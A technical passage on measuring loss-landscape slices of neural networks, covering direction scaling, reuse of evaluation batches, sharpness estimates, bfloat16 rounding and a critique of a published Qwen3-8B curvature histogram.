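Filter normalisation keeps the vector v and the signs of u's entries, but replaces the magnitudes of those entries with the norms of the weight rows. The result still has rank one, but it is generally no longer a singular direction of the gradient.

For example, let u = (0.96, −0.28) and let both rows of the weights have norm 2. The singular direction moves the first row 3.4 times as far as the second. After filter normalisation, both rows move by 2. A row where uᵢ is almost zero, perhaps only because of sampling noise, would also move by the full norm of its weights. If uᵢ is exactly zero, the formula divides by zero.

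How much filter normalisation changes the direction depends on how evenly u is spread over the rows. If all the weight rows have the same norm and the entries of u are normally distributed, the new direction has an overlap of about 0.80 with the old one, so its slope per unit length is about 80% of σ₁. If nearly all of u is in one of 768 rows, the overlap can fall to about 0.04, and a plot along the new direction would show little about the gradient's leading direction.

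### Scaling by a matrix norm or by an optimizer step

Multiplying all of uvᵀ by a single number preserves the singular direction. That number could be the Frobenius norm of the weight matrix, ‖W‖, which amounts to layer normalisation for a single matrix. If down_proj grows by a factor of 10, the displacement at α = 1 does too, so the slice does not change.

A displacement of this size is a problem for a rank-one direction, which puts the entire norm into one singular value. Suppose that down_proj in the LLaMA-160M model has random entries with a root-mean-square of 0.02, a common starting value for language models. The matrix is 768 by 3,072 and has 1,536² entries, so its Frobenius norm is 0.02 × 1,536, or about 31. That norm is spread over 768 singular values, the largest of which is about 1.7. A random direction with the same norm spreads it out in the same way. The rank-one direction has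 only one nonzero singular value, which is about 31, or about 18 times the largest in the weights.

A window from −1 to 1 in these units would extend far beyond changes that are small compared with the weights. One could use a narrower window, such as ±0.05, or scale the direction by the largest singular value of W instead. Both choices preserve the singular direction and cancel a common factor of 10.

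Another option is to scale the direction by the length of the optimizer's step, so that α counts steps. The slice then still depends on the size of the weights. Muon's step has the same length whether the weights are large or small, so after the factor-of-ten rescaling, one step changes down_proj by a tenth of the previous fraction. AdamW does nearly the same, because it divides each gradient by its recent size. With SGD, the gradient also shrinks by a factor of 10, so the fraction falls to a hundredth. These differences are real, because two networks that compute the same function can respond differently to the next update. Scaling by the step is therefore useful for studying training, but when comparing networks that may differ only in scale, it is better to scale by the weights.

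| Scaling of uvᵀ | Keeps the singular direction | Cancels a common factor of 10 | Length at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit length | yes | no | 1 |
| Row by row | no | yes | 31 |
| Frobenius norm of W | yes | yes | 31 |
| Largest singular value of W | yes | yes | about 1.7 |
| One Muon step at the peak learning rate | yes | no | about 0.22 or 1.1 |

The lengths are for a 768 by 3,072 matrix with random entries of typical size 0.02. Muon has two values because the paper by Long and colleagues contains an inconsistency.

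### The LLaMA-160M window in optimizer steps

In a matrix of this shape, the unit-length directions of Long and colleagues have a root-mean-square entry of 1/1,536, or about 0.00065. Converting a distance of one into training steps requires Muon's full update rule, which *MeqMuon* (2026) gives as

W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηρ√max(m, n) · U.

Here U is the momentum matrix with its singular values set to one, η is the learning rate, λ is the weight-decay coefficient and m × n is the shape of the matrix. The root-mean-square entry of U is 1/√max(m, n), so the square root in the formula raises it to one, and ρ sets the typical size of the update. The usual value is ρ = 0.2, which, according to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), matches the size of AdamW's updates and lets Muon use the same nominal learning rate.

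In their main text, Long and colleagues multiply the step by 0.2√d. Their appendix on the LLaMA run gives √max(m, n), without the 0.2. If d is the longer side of the matrix, as in their separate matrix-factorisation experiment, the two factors differ by five. With η = 0.02, the step along each singular direction is

0.02 × 0.2 × √3,072 ≈ 0.22, or 0.02 × √3,072 ≈ 1.1.

*AdaMuon* (2025) gives a typical AdamW update size of 0.2 before multiplication by the learning rate. At the AdamW run's learning rate of 0.0003, each step changes a typical weight in down_proj by 0.00006 and moves the whole matrix by about 0.09. The matrix can't move farther than that along any single direction.

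| | Muon, with the 0.2 | Muon, without it | AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical change per weight | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.00006 |
| Length of the whole step | 6.1 | 31 | 0.09 |
| Length along one singular direction | 0.22 | 1.1 | at most 0.09 |
| Steps from α = 0 to 1, at peak rate | 4.5 | 0.9 | at least 11 |
| The same at 1% of the peak rate | 450 | 90 | at least 1,100 |

These counts are based on the assumption that every step goes in the same direction and that Muon's momentum has the same singular directions as the gradient. The table therefore gives only orders of magnitude and can't be used to predict where training would go.

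The last row matters because the learning rate changed during training. Long and colleagues held it at its peak for 9,000 steps, then lowered it to 1% of the peak over the last 1,000. They drew five of their six slices at the peak rate and the sixth, at step 10,000, at 1% of it. If the factor of 0.2 applies, the same window extends about 4.5 Muon steps from the centre in the first five slices and about 450 in the last. The grid spacing of 0.05 is less than a quarter of a Muon step at the peak rate but about 23 steps at the end, so a single late step along these axes could not reach even the nearest grid points.

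The size of the window relative to the weights also differs between runs. At the assumed starting size, a displacement of one is about 3% of the Frobenius norm of down_proj and 60% of its largest singular value. These fractions change as the weights grow. Even with the smaller factor, Muon changes a typical weight 67 times as much per step as AdamW does, because the paper pairs the factor with a learning rate 67 times as high.

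As a rough estimate, if successive steps pointed in unrelated directions, 9,000 steps at the peak learning rate with the paper's weight decay of 0.01 would increase Muon's typical weight from 0.02 to about 0.2, while AdamW's would stay close to 0.02. A displacement of one would then be about 0.3% of the matrix norm in the Muon run and 3% in the AdamW run. The true growth could be larger, because momentum makes neighbouring steps similar, or smaller, if later steps undo earlier ones.

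By the rescaling argument, a tenfold difference in norm can produce a hundredfold difference in curvature when other weights compensate for it. Comparing the two runs therefore requires the norm of down_proj at each checkpoint. Long and colleagues track effective rank (how evenly the singular values are spread), spike range and the loss at the centre, but the norm can't be recovered from these three quantities.

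### Exploding losses in wide windows

Filter normalisation has problems even with the random directions Li and colleagues designed it for. Gabdullin (2024), in *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes*, plotted slices of six types of image classifier and found that the loss often rose so steeply that the plots were useless. Four of the six (LeNet, ResNet, AlexNet and SqueezeNet) had this "value explosion" in at least some settings. No normalisation method prevented it in every case, and filter normalisation always produced it in networks prone to it.

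According to Gabdullin, the explosion occurs because normalisation limits the change in the weights but not the change in each layer's output. Batch normalisation does not correct the outputs because, when a trained network is in use, it relies on averages stored during training, which no longer fit once the weights have moved. Recomputing the averages for each batch stopped the explosion in ResNet but not in the other three networks.

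The width of the window probably explains much of this. Gabdullin varied both coordinates from −20 to 20. With filter normalisation, a coordinate of 20 moves each filter by 20 times its own norm. If each of eight successive layers multiplied its input by about 20 times as much as before, the final output would grow by a factor of 20⁸, or about 26 billion. The result is stronger evidence against wide windows than against filter normalisation near the centre.

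Value explosion is unlikely to affect the down_proj slices because only one matrix changes, by a small fraction of its norm, and LLaMA's normalisation layers recompute their scale from the current input. Gabdullin's tests found no explosion in any setting for a vision transformer, which is built from the same kinds of layers as a language model.

### Symmetries that a single scale factor does not remove

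The rescalings so far multiply a whole matrix by one factor. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) describes a finer symmetry, in which every hidden neuron has its own factor. A LLaMA feed-forward block has this symmetry too, because dividing any row of up_proj by a nonzero number and multiplying the matching column of down_proj by the same number leaves the block's output unchanged. A block with 3,072 hidden neurons therefore has 3,072 independent factors, and scaling by the norm of the whole matrix corrects only for a factor that they all share.

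Unequal factors also change the singular directions. The earlier gradient with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5) has the leading right singular vector (0.71, 0.71). Multiplying the second column of the weights by 10 divides the second column of the gradient by 10, giving rows (5, 0.4) and (4, 0.5). The leading right singular vector is now about (0.995, 0.097). The network still computes the same function, but the slice changes almost only the first column. No choice of axis scale can correct this, because the two slices lie in different planes. Filter normalisation doesn't help either, since each row of down_proj contains weights from all the columns.

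An alternative is to remove the redundant scale before plotting, as Miyagawa (2026) illustrates in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*. The paper plots two slices for a small ReLU network trained on handwritten digits: an ordinary slice along random filter-normalised directions, and one with the scale of the neurons factored out. The comparison is only an illustration from one network, and the accompanying theorems assume a squared-error loss and a perfect fit to the training data, neither of which holds in language-model pre-training.

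Attention layers, which let each token draw on information from others, allow even more changes to the weights that leave the layer's output unchanged. Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) note in *Hide & Seek* that attention uses some pairs of weight matrices only through their product, GHᵀ. For any invertible matrix A, replacing G with GA⁻¹ and H with HAᵀ leaves this product unchanged. Dividing G by 10 and multiplying H by 10 is the special case where A is 10 times the identity. A layer with a single attention head of full width d has 4d² weights, and two symmetries of this kind make half of those dimensions redundant. LLaMA's method of encoding word positions restricts A for the query and key matrices, but not for the value and output matrices.

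These attention symmetries do not affect a slice that moves only down_proj, because replacing G and H in this way changes neither the gradient of down_proj nor the loss anywhere on the slice. They do affect probes that move many matrices together, such as those of Wu and colleagues and of Shivagunde and colleagues.

Da Silva and colleagues think the same symmetries explain why sharpness has poorly predicted how well transformers do on new data. An existing correction, adaptive sharpness, lets larger weights move further, much as filter normalisation does, but does not account for the full set of matrices A. Their measure treats all equivalent networks as a single point and moves between points along curved paths. On vision transformers and language models, it correlated more strongly with performance on new data than any earlier measure they knew of. Replacing the curved paths with straight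 lines reduces their measure to adaptive sharpness, and they found the curved part crucial to the stronger correlation. Rescaling the axes of a slice can't add the curved part, because the weights still move only along straight lines.

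## Averaging the loss over batches

A slice uses one sample of data to compute the gradient that sets its directions and another to compute the loss at each grid point. The LLaMA-160M probe uses 50 batches for the gradient and 10 for the losses. Sampling errors in the gradient change which plane the slice shows, while errors in the losses change the heights plotted over it. If both calculations use the same data, their errors are no longer independent, and the slice can look steeper or more curved than the true surface.

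### The same evaluation batches at every grid point

The average loss over n sequences estimates the network's average loss over all the text they were sampled from. If the losses of individual sequences have standard deviation s, the typical error of the estimate, called the standard error, is s/√n. With s = 0.5 and ten batches of 512 sequences, n is 5,120 and the standard error is about 0.007.

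The shape of a slice depends on differences between grid points. If each point gets fresh batches, the two errors are independent, and the standard error of a difference is √2 × 0.007, or about 0.01. If both points use the same sequences, most of the error cancels, because a sequence that is hard for one set of weights is almost equally hard for the other. When the two losses of a sequence have correlation ρ, the standard error is

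0.007 × √(2(1 − ρ)).

For ρ = 0.999 this is about 0.0003. Fresh batches would need a thousand times as much data to do as well.

Using fresh batches at each point particularly distorts the spike range, because the range depends on extreme values. If the loss were perfectly flat along the leading direction, independent errors of 0.007 at 41 points would still make the highest and lowest measured losses differ by about 0.03. With ten batches of 8 sequences each, they would differ by about 0.24. Curvature estimates are affected even more. With errors of 0.007, an estimate from three neighbouring points 0.05 apart would have a standard error of nearly 7, because the formula divides by 0.05².

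Long and colleagues average the loss over "10 independent batches" at each grid point but do not specify whether every point gets the same ten. They stream their data, so a program that reads the next ten batches at each point would use different ones every time. Storing ten batches before the scan and reusing them at every point avoids this.

Using shared batches makes a slice smooth, but the slice shows the loss surface only for those sequences, and its slope and curvature may differ from those of the full data. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training*, measured this variation in Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights, while classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They fixed one random direction, moved the weights slightly forward and backward along it, and compared the two losses on the same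 batch. They did this for 200 batches at each of several batch sizes from 2 to 256. The variance of the estimated slope fell in proportion to batch size, but the noise was as large as the typical slope until the batch reached 128 to 256 examples. A second slice on another set of shared batches would reveal this kind of error.

### Choosing and judging a direction on the same data

Averaging the loss over batches reduces errors that are independent of the direction. If a direction was chosen because it looks extreme on a sample, that sample's errors are not independent of it, because they influenced the choice.

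If a hundred directions all have a true slope of zero, and a sample measures each slope with an error of standard deviation 1, the steepest will have a measured slope of about 2.5. Measuring that direction again on the same sample gives 2.5 again, no matter how many grid points or repeats are added, while a new sample gives zero on average. A larger sample reduces the bias by reducing all the errors, but the bias is still always toward a steeper slope.

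The leading singular direction has this bias in its slope, as the section on building a slice explained. Tatzel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Mini-Batch Quadratics for Applications in Deep Learning*, showed that curvature has it too. Let u₁ be the direction of highest curvature on one batch, that is, the eigenvector of the batch's Hessian with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁. On a second batch, whose Hessian H̃ has eigenvalues λ̃ₚ and eigenvectors ũₚ, the curvature along u₁ is

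u₁ᵀ H̃ u₁ = Σₚ λ̃ₚ (u₁ · ũₚ)².

The squared overlaps add up to one, so the curvature along u₁ on the second batch is a weighted average of that batch's eigenvalues and cannot exceed the largest of them. It could fall below λ₁ because the second batch has smaller eigenvalues or because its eigenvectors point elsewhere. Tatzel and colleagues compared three batches and found very similar eigenvalues but poorly aligned eigenvectors, so misalignment was the main cause. For example, suppose u₁ has curvature 100 on its own batch. If a tenth of its squared overlap is with second-batch eigenvectors of curvature 100 and the rest is with eigenvectors of curvature near zero, its curvature on the second batch is about 10.

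They trained an image classifier, ALL-CNN-C, on CIFAR-100 and removed its dropout layers, which switch off random parts of the network, so that the choice of data was the only source of randomness. For each of three batches of 512 images, they computed the 100 directions of highest curvature, using a standard approximation to the Hessian. They then measured the curvature along those directions on the same batch, on the other batches and on the full training set. Curvature measured on the same batch was about ten times the full-data value, while other batches gave values close to it. The bias was smaller with batches of 2,048 images but did not disappear, and it was larger in deeper and wider networks.

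Slopes were biased less along these directions, but far more along the search directions of conjugate gradients, a method for minimizing a quadratic approximation of the loss. Those directions are built from a batch's gradients, so they are steep on that batch. The slope was always downhill on the batch but uphill on the full data for most of the directions.

The remedy is to keep the directions from the first batch and measure slope and curvature on a second. This roughly doubles the running time, so Tatzel and colleagues compared one batch of 1,024 images with two of 512. In five runs of 30 steps, conjugate gradients with a single batch improved the classifier quickly and then diverged. With two batches it remained stable, although its best result was slightly worse, probably because the search directions came from half as much data. They also tested the Laplace approximation, which uses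 curvature to estimate how uncertain a network's predictions are. It closely matched the result from all 40,000 training images when the batches were separate, but with a single batch it was erratic when the estimate relied mainly on measured curvature.

The batch used to choose a direction has to be different from the batch used to measure along it. Using separate batches for the gradient and the Hessian does not ensure this, because the Hessian's batch can still supply both the eigenvectors and the curvatures along them.

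Fixing this for a slice takes no extra computation, because the loss at each grid point has to be evaluated on some batches anyway, and these can be held-out ones. Wu and colleagues use held-out data this way for their singular-direction probes. Long and colleagues do not specify whether their ten evaluation batches were among the 50 that produced the directions. Any overlap would make the leading direction look steeper than it is. The factor of ten probably overstates this risk for their slices, because it comes from directions chosen for high curvature on a single batch, while theirs come from a gradient averaged over 50.

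### Sharpness on a mini-batch and on the full data

Sharpness is the curvature of the loss along its direction of greatest curvature. It is higher on small batches than on the full dataset because that direction is found separately for each batch. Suppose a dataset has two examples with diagonal Hessians, one with entries 2 and 0 and the other with 0 and 2. Each example alone has a sharpness of 2, but their average has 1 and 1 on the diagonal, so the full-data sharpness is 1. Curvature along a fixed direction does average to the full-data value. Along the first coordinate, for example, it is 2 on one example and 0 on the other, which averages to the full-data curvature of 1.

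Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) proved in *Edge of Stochastic Stability* that for fixed weights, the gap between the average sharpness of batches and the full-data sharpness shrinks in proportion to 1/b, where b is the batch size. Training with small batches also leads to different weights, and this effect is harder to predict.

The background is a result about gradient descent on the full data. On a parabola with curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate, so the steps overshoot by more and more once λ exceeds 2/η. In neural networks, sharpness tends to rise to about 2/η and then hover there, a pattern known as the edge of stability. With mini-batches, the full-data sharpness levels off lower, and smaller batches lower it further. Andreyev and Beneventano found that a different quantity settles at 2/η:

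Batch Sharpness = E[gᵀ H g] / E[‖g‖²],

where g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the same random batch, and E is the average over batches. It measures the curvature that each batch's loss has along the step that batch produces. This uses the same data twice on purpose, because an optimizer does so at every step.

To test which quantity limits training, they raised the learning rate partway through a run. The loss spiked even though full-data sharpness was below both the old and new values of 2/η, so full-data sharpness could not have been the limit. Their experiments cover only image classifiers trained with plain SGD at mostly fixed learning rates.

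Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, derived a formula for how far the full-data sharpness settles below 2/η:

gap = ηβσ² / (4α).

Here σ² is the variance of the gradient noise along the sharpest direction, α is the rate at which training pushes sharpness up, and β is the strength of the effect that pushes it back down. Doubling the batch size halves σ² and should therefore halve the gap if α and β stay the same. Andreyev and Beneventano found no single power law across batch sizes, and the level depended on the path training had taken, which suggests that α and β do not stay the same.

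Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, extended the comparison to Adam and to GPT-2 medium, a language model with 355 million weights. At each measured step, they took readings on both the step's own batch and the full set of 64 sequences. They tracked active curvature, the curvature along the gradient after Adam's rescaling. Active curvature usually settled near the stability threshold with full-data gradients, but it fell as the batches shrank when Adam's momentum was at its usual setting of 0.9.

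Researchers rarely measure sharpness directly in larger language models, because fast attention code often lacks the second derivatives that the calculation needs. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) instead increase the size of an optimizer step until the loss after the step is higher than before it. They define the critical sharpness as 2/η_c, where η_c is the learning rate at which this happens. The measurement takes five or six forward passes, and they used it on models with up to 7 billion weights. On a quadratic surface, critical sharpness equals the curvature along the step divided by the slope, so it too depends on the choice of data. If a fresh batch halves the slope and leaves the curvature unchanged, critical sharpness doubles.

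The choice of data for a slice therefore depends on the question. A large held-out sample is right for the shape of the overall loss. Explaining why a particular training step was unstable requires the batch used for that step, because mini-batch training does not take place on one fixed surface, as *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) points out.

### Rounding in bfloat16

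Small displacements can also disappear through rounding, as the earlier bfloat16 example showed. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, give the spacing between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers near a weight w as

2^(⌊log₂|w|⌋ − 7),

where the brackets mean rounding down. A weight that is already a bfloat16 number keeps its value unless the change exceeds half the spacing, or about 0.00006 for a weight of 0.02.

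One grid step in the LLaMA-160M probe changes a typical entry by about 0.00003, too little to move such a weight. At α = 0.1 the intended change is 0.000065, just over the threshold, and the weight moves by a full spacing of 0.00012, nearly twice as far as it should. At α = 1 it moves by five spacings instead of 5.3, an error of 6%. Rounding therefore causes the largest relative errors near the centre, where one would measure slope and curvature, and has less effect on the spike range across the whole window.

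bfloat16 numbers are more closely spaced near zero, so a small step can change some weights and leave others unchanged. According to *Steepest Paths First* (2026), only the entries that round to a new value contribute to the movement along the direction. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) states that the rounding errors can cancel on average if the unrounded weights are spread evenly between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers. Weights that start exactly on bfloat16 numbers are not spread this way, and rounding removes every small enough change to them.

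Such losses can have large effects. Gao and Gao studied reinforcement learning in which the optimizer keeps 32-bit weights but a copy rounded to bfloat16 generates the text. After one optimizer step on 64 logic puzzles, the model's accuracy with 32-bit weights rose from 0.17 to 0.84. The bfloat16 copy was still at 0.19 after three steps.

Long and colleagues trained "entirely in bfloat16" but do not say what precision they used to evaluate the slices, and they list the effect of low-precision noise on their theory as an open problem. If the slices used bfloat16 weights, rounding could affect the two optimizers differently. By the rough estimate in the previous section, Muon's typical weight may grow to about 0.2, where adjacent bfloat16 values are about 0.001 apart. Even at α = 1, a typical weight would then change by less than that gap.

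The number format may also have affected training. At the peak learning rate, AdamW's typical update of 0.00006 is at the rounding threshold for a weight of 0.02, whereas Muon's is 0.004 or more, far above it. If the optimizers had no higher-precision copy of the weights, AdamW would have lost many of its updates to rounding, and almost all of them once the learning rate had fallen to 1% of its peak. Part of the difference between the runs would then be due to the number format.

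Evaluating the slice in 32-bit precision would correct the displacement. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) measured the smallest possible change in a model's outputs in three formats. The change was 8 times smaller in fp16, another 16-bit format, than in bfloat16, and in 32-bit it was 8,192 times smaller than in fp16. Near 0.02, one grid step would span about 17,000 of the gaps between adjacent 32-bit numbers. But storing the displaced matrix in 32 bits does not help if the software rounds it to bfloat16 before each multiplication, as mixed-precision training commonly does.

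Rank-one directions allow another solution, which leaves the stored weights unchanged. If h is the input to down_proj, moving the matrix by α u₁v₁ᵀ adds α u₁(v₁ᵀh) to its output. A program can compute this term separately in 32-bit precision and add it to the output. This works only if later layers do not round the term away.

Finite differences can still work at low precision. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) compared bfloat16 estimates with exact derivatives in GPT2-Large and found good agreement for a middle range of step sizes. Rounding made the estimates less accurate at smaller steps, and larger steps left the region where the approximation holds. More precise arithmetic would widen the usable range of step sizes, but it would not reduce sampling noise or same-data bias.

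### The Qwen3-8B curvature histogram

Chaubard and colleagues also published, in September 2026, a histogram of curvature in Qwen3-8B along 8,000 random directions. They estimated each value from three losses:

ĉ = [L(θ + εz) − 2L(θ) + L(θ − εz)] / ε².

Each entry of z is +1 or −1, ε is 0.0001, and the batch has 128 sequences. They give the range as "−40^8 to 30^8" and conclude that the surface is very badly conditioned, meaning its curvature differs enormously between directions.

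Multiplying these values by ε² = 10⁻⁸ recovers the combination of three losses behind each one. Taken literally, −40⁸ would require the three losses to combine to about −65,000, which is impossible. The intended value is probably −40 × 10⁸, which corresponds to −40. Since this kind of loss cannot be negative, the loss at the centre would have to be at least 20, but guessing evenly among 150,000 possible tokens gives a loss of only about 12. The likely explanation is that the published algorithm adds up the losses from successive parts of a batch instead of averaging them. If the 128 sequences were processed in eight parts of 16, the size used in the paper's experiments on another model, a total of 20 would average 2.5 per part, which is an ordinary loss.

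Most of the remaining size comes from the length of z, which is about 90,000 because z has 8 billion entries of ±1. Dividing 40 × 10⁸ by the squared length gives a directional curvature of 0.5. Averaging over the eight parts reduces this to about 0.06, which is unremarkable.

Rescaling does not explain why the values swing so far in both directions, because it leaves their signs and ratios unchanged. On a quadratic surface, the average of ĉ over random ±1 directions is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, and its standard deviation is at most √2 times the Hessian's Frobenius norm. A standard deviation of 10⁸, which the reported extremes make plausible, would require a norm of at least 7 × 10⁷. If a single eigenvalue accounted for that norm, plain gradient descent would be stable only at learning rates below about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The surface is probably not quadratic over the distance involved.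 Each weight moves by only 0.0001, but the whole move is about 9 long. Chaubard and colleagues' bound on the error of ĉ grows with the cube of the length of z, so it does little to limit the error at this distance.

Single-batch noise is a weaker explanation. The algorithm uses the same data for all three losses, so most of the noise should cancel. Even if each loss used a fresh batch, with a standard deviation of 0.5 per sequence, noise would contribute only about 10⁷ to ĉ, or 9 × 10⁷ if the losses were summed over eight parts. Reusing the data doesn't introduce bias, because the directions are random. The histogram may still describe the batch used better than it describes the full dataset.

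Rounding error is harder to rule out. The paper's memory figure of 60 GB for a model with 30 billion weights implies two bytes per weight. The algorithm changes the weights in place, adding εz, subtracting 2εz and adding εz again. Near 0.04, bfloat16 values are 0.00024 apart. If a weight of 0.04 has an entry of +1 in z, adding ε leaves it unchanged after rounding, subtracting 2ε lowers it by one spacing, and adding ε again leaves it at that lower value. The forward and backward moves are unequal, so the slope no longer cancels out of ĉ. Unless the program restores the weights from a copy, such shifts can also build up over thousands of directions while L(θ) still refers to the original weights.

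Repeating the measurement in 32-bit precision with ε halved would help separate these explanations. Halving ε would leave the true curvature unchanged but quadruple the contribution to ĉ from any fixed-size error in the losses. Until then, the histogram is weak evidence about the curvature of Qwen3-8B.

### What to report with a slice

- The number and length of the sequences used for the directions and for the losses, and whether the two samples overlap.
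- Whether every grid point used the same evaluation batches, with dropout switched off.
- Error bars for differences from the centre, computed sequence by sequence. Saving 5,120 losses at each of 1,681 grid points takes only about 34 MB in 32-bit numbers.
- A repeat with a second set of evaluation batches, and another with directions from a second set of gradient batches.
- Results from several training runs when the slice compares optimizers, since more batches from one run say nothing about variation between runs.
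- The number format of the checkpoint, of the displaced weights and of the multiplications, with a 32-bit check along at least one line.
- For any curvature value, the length of the direction, the step size, and whether the loss is a sum or an average.

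## Reading slope and curvature from a slice

With accurate losses at every grid point, one can calculate the slope and curvature of the loss within the plane of the slice. These are also the slope and curvature of the full loss surface along directions in the plane. A slice can therefore prove that the full surface has strong or negative curvature, but it cannot rule out either, because it contains no information about directions outside the plane.

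### The slice's 2 by 2 Hessian

Raising α slightly changes every weight in proportion to its entry in d₁, so the slope along the first axis is d₁ᵀg, where g is the gradient. Differentiating again brings in the full Hessian H. The second derivatives at the centre form a 2 by 2 matrix with A and C on the diagonal and B in the other two places:

A = d₁ᵀHd₁, B = d₁ᵀHd₂, C = d₂ᵀHd₂.

Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing High-Dimensional Loss Landscapes with Hessian Directions*, give its eigenvalues as

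κ± = ½(A + C ± √((A − C)² + 4B²)).

Plots along the two axes show only A and C, so the mixed term B is easy to overlook. If A = C = 2 and B = 3, the loss bends upward along both axes, but the eigenvalues are 5 and −1, and the loss bends downward along the diagonal β = −α. The full grid shows this downward bend, which does not appear in the two axis plots.

Now suppose that d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular and have length one, as singular directions do. Any unit step within the plane is then a unit step in weight space. As the previous section showed, the curvature along such a step is a weighted average of H's eigenvalues, so it can't fall outside their range:

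λ_min ≤ κ₋ ≤ κ₊ ≤ λ_max.

If a slice has κ₊ = 50, the sharpness is therefore at least 50, and if it has κ₋ = −3, H has an eigenvalue of −3 or lower. The sharpness can still be higher than κ₊, and the lowest eigenvalue can be lower than κ₋. For example, the three-weight loss from the first section had a Hessian with eigenvalues 20, 2 and −2. Its first slice has curvatures of 20 and 2 and misses the −2, while its second has curvatures of 2 and −2 and misses the 20.

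Cauchy's interlacing theorem implies that the second-largest eigenvalue of H is at least κ₋. If both curvatures of a slice exceed 30, for example, H has at least two eigenvalues above 30.

If a direction's length isn't 1, the slice's curvature must be divided by the length squared before the bounds apply. For a direction of length 31, that factor is 31², or about 960. The LLaMA-160M slices need no such correction, but they vary only down_proj, so their curvatures lie between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of that matrix's block of the Hessian.

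The curvature in a slice reaches both bounds when the slice's directions are the eigenvectors with the largest and smallest eigenvalues. Böttcher and Wheeler drew such a slice for ResNet-56, an image classifier with 855,770 weights. The two eigenvalues were 5,007.9 and −16.4, and the plot showed a saddle. The same network seemed to be at a minimum when plotted along random directions, which mostly reflect the average curvature.

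### The spike range mixes slope and curvature

The spike range is the highest loss along β = 0 minus the lowest. Long and colleagues call this variation "macro curvature", but it can depend entirely on the slope.

Suppose that the loss along the leading direction, measured from its value at the centre, is sα + hα²/2, with a positive slope s and a positive curvature h. The lowest point of this parabola is at α = −s/h. If h is at most s, that point lies at or beyond the left edge of the window, and the loss rises all the way from α = −1 to α = 1. The range is then

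(s + h/2) − (−s + h/2) = 2s.

The curvature cancels because it raises both ends equally. If h is greater than s, the lowest point is inside the window, at a loss of −s²/(2h). The highest is still s + h/2, at the right edge, so the range is

s + h/2 + s²/(2h) = (s + h)²/(2h).

| Slope s | Curvature h | Spike range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.026 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.2 |
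| 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The range falls by a factor of nearly eight from the first row to the second, although the curvature is the same. The other three rows have the same range as the first, although one surface is a straight ramp, one bends downward and one is a bowl eight times as curved. For negative h, the formulas hold with |h| in place of h, so a bowl can never be told from a dome by the range alone.

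Along the leading singular direction, the slope at the centre is σ₁ when measured on the batches that produced the gradient. If the loss is roughly quadratic and the curvature is no larger than σ₁, the spike range is 2σ₁, which can be computed from the singular value decomposition before evaluating any grid point. A smaller spike range for Muon would therefore fit the claim by Long and colleagues that Muon suppresses "gradient spikes", but it would not show that Muon had reached a region of lower curvature.

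The 41 losses along the line are enough to separate the slope term s from the curvature term h. On a quadratic, s is half the difference between the losses at the two ends, and h is the sum of those two losses minus twice the loss at the centre. Publishing s and h next to the range would take no extra computation.

### Gradient singular directions and Hessian eigenvectors

A large slope could still be indirect evidence of curvature if the gradient tended to point along the sharpest directions, but the definitions don't require this. A singular direction is computed from first derivatives, whereas a Hessian eigenvector, a direction D for which H[D] = λD, depends on second derivatives.

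Take the familiar gradient G with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), let D₂ be its second singular direction, and let the loss be

L(W) = ⟨G, W⟩ + 10⟨D₂, W⟩².

At W = 0, the slope along the leading direction is 9 and the curvature is zero. Along D₂, the slope is only 1, but the curvature is 20. The two kinds of direction can also differ in rank, because a singular direction always has rank one, while an eigenvector written as a matrix can have any rank.

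Some overlap between the gradient and the sharp directions is still to be expected. If the weights are displaced from the bottom of a quadratic bowl by xᵢ along eigenvector i, the slope along that eigenvector is λᵢxᵢ, where λᵢ is the curvature. When the displacements are equal, the slopes are proportional to the curvatures, so the gradient has larger components along the sharper directions.

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found a strong lean of this kind in image classifiers. With k classes, the Hessian had about k eigenvalues much larger than the rest. Early in training, the share of the gradient's squared length that lay in the space of those k eigenvectors grew to nearly one. The weights numbered in the thousands or millions, and k was 10. They also measured a quantity that does not require computing eigenvectors:

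overlap = gᵀHg / (‖g‖ · ‖Hg‖).

The overlap equals 1 when the gradient g is an eigenvector of the Hessian with a positive eigenvalue. Across the networks tested, including one trained with Adam, the average overlap late in training ranged from 0.86 to 0.99.

The gradient's direction within the sharp subspace looked random, so these values do not mean that it was close to a single eigenvector. Gur-Ari and colleagues calculated that a random vector in that subspace would have an overlap of about 0.87 if the eigenvalues rose in equal steps from near zero. With ten such eigenvalues, the curvature along a random direction in the subspace would average 55% of the sharpness, and the direction's squared overlap with the sharpest eigenvector would average only 0.1.

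They also suggested that training might take place mostly within this subspace. Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested the idea on three small networks: a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a transformer that classified sentences by sentiment. They trained each with SGD until at least 95% of the gradient's length lay in the sharp subspace. When they then kept only the part of each update inside that subspace, the training loss stopped falling. When they instead removed that part and kept the small remainder, training went on as well as before.

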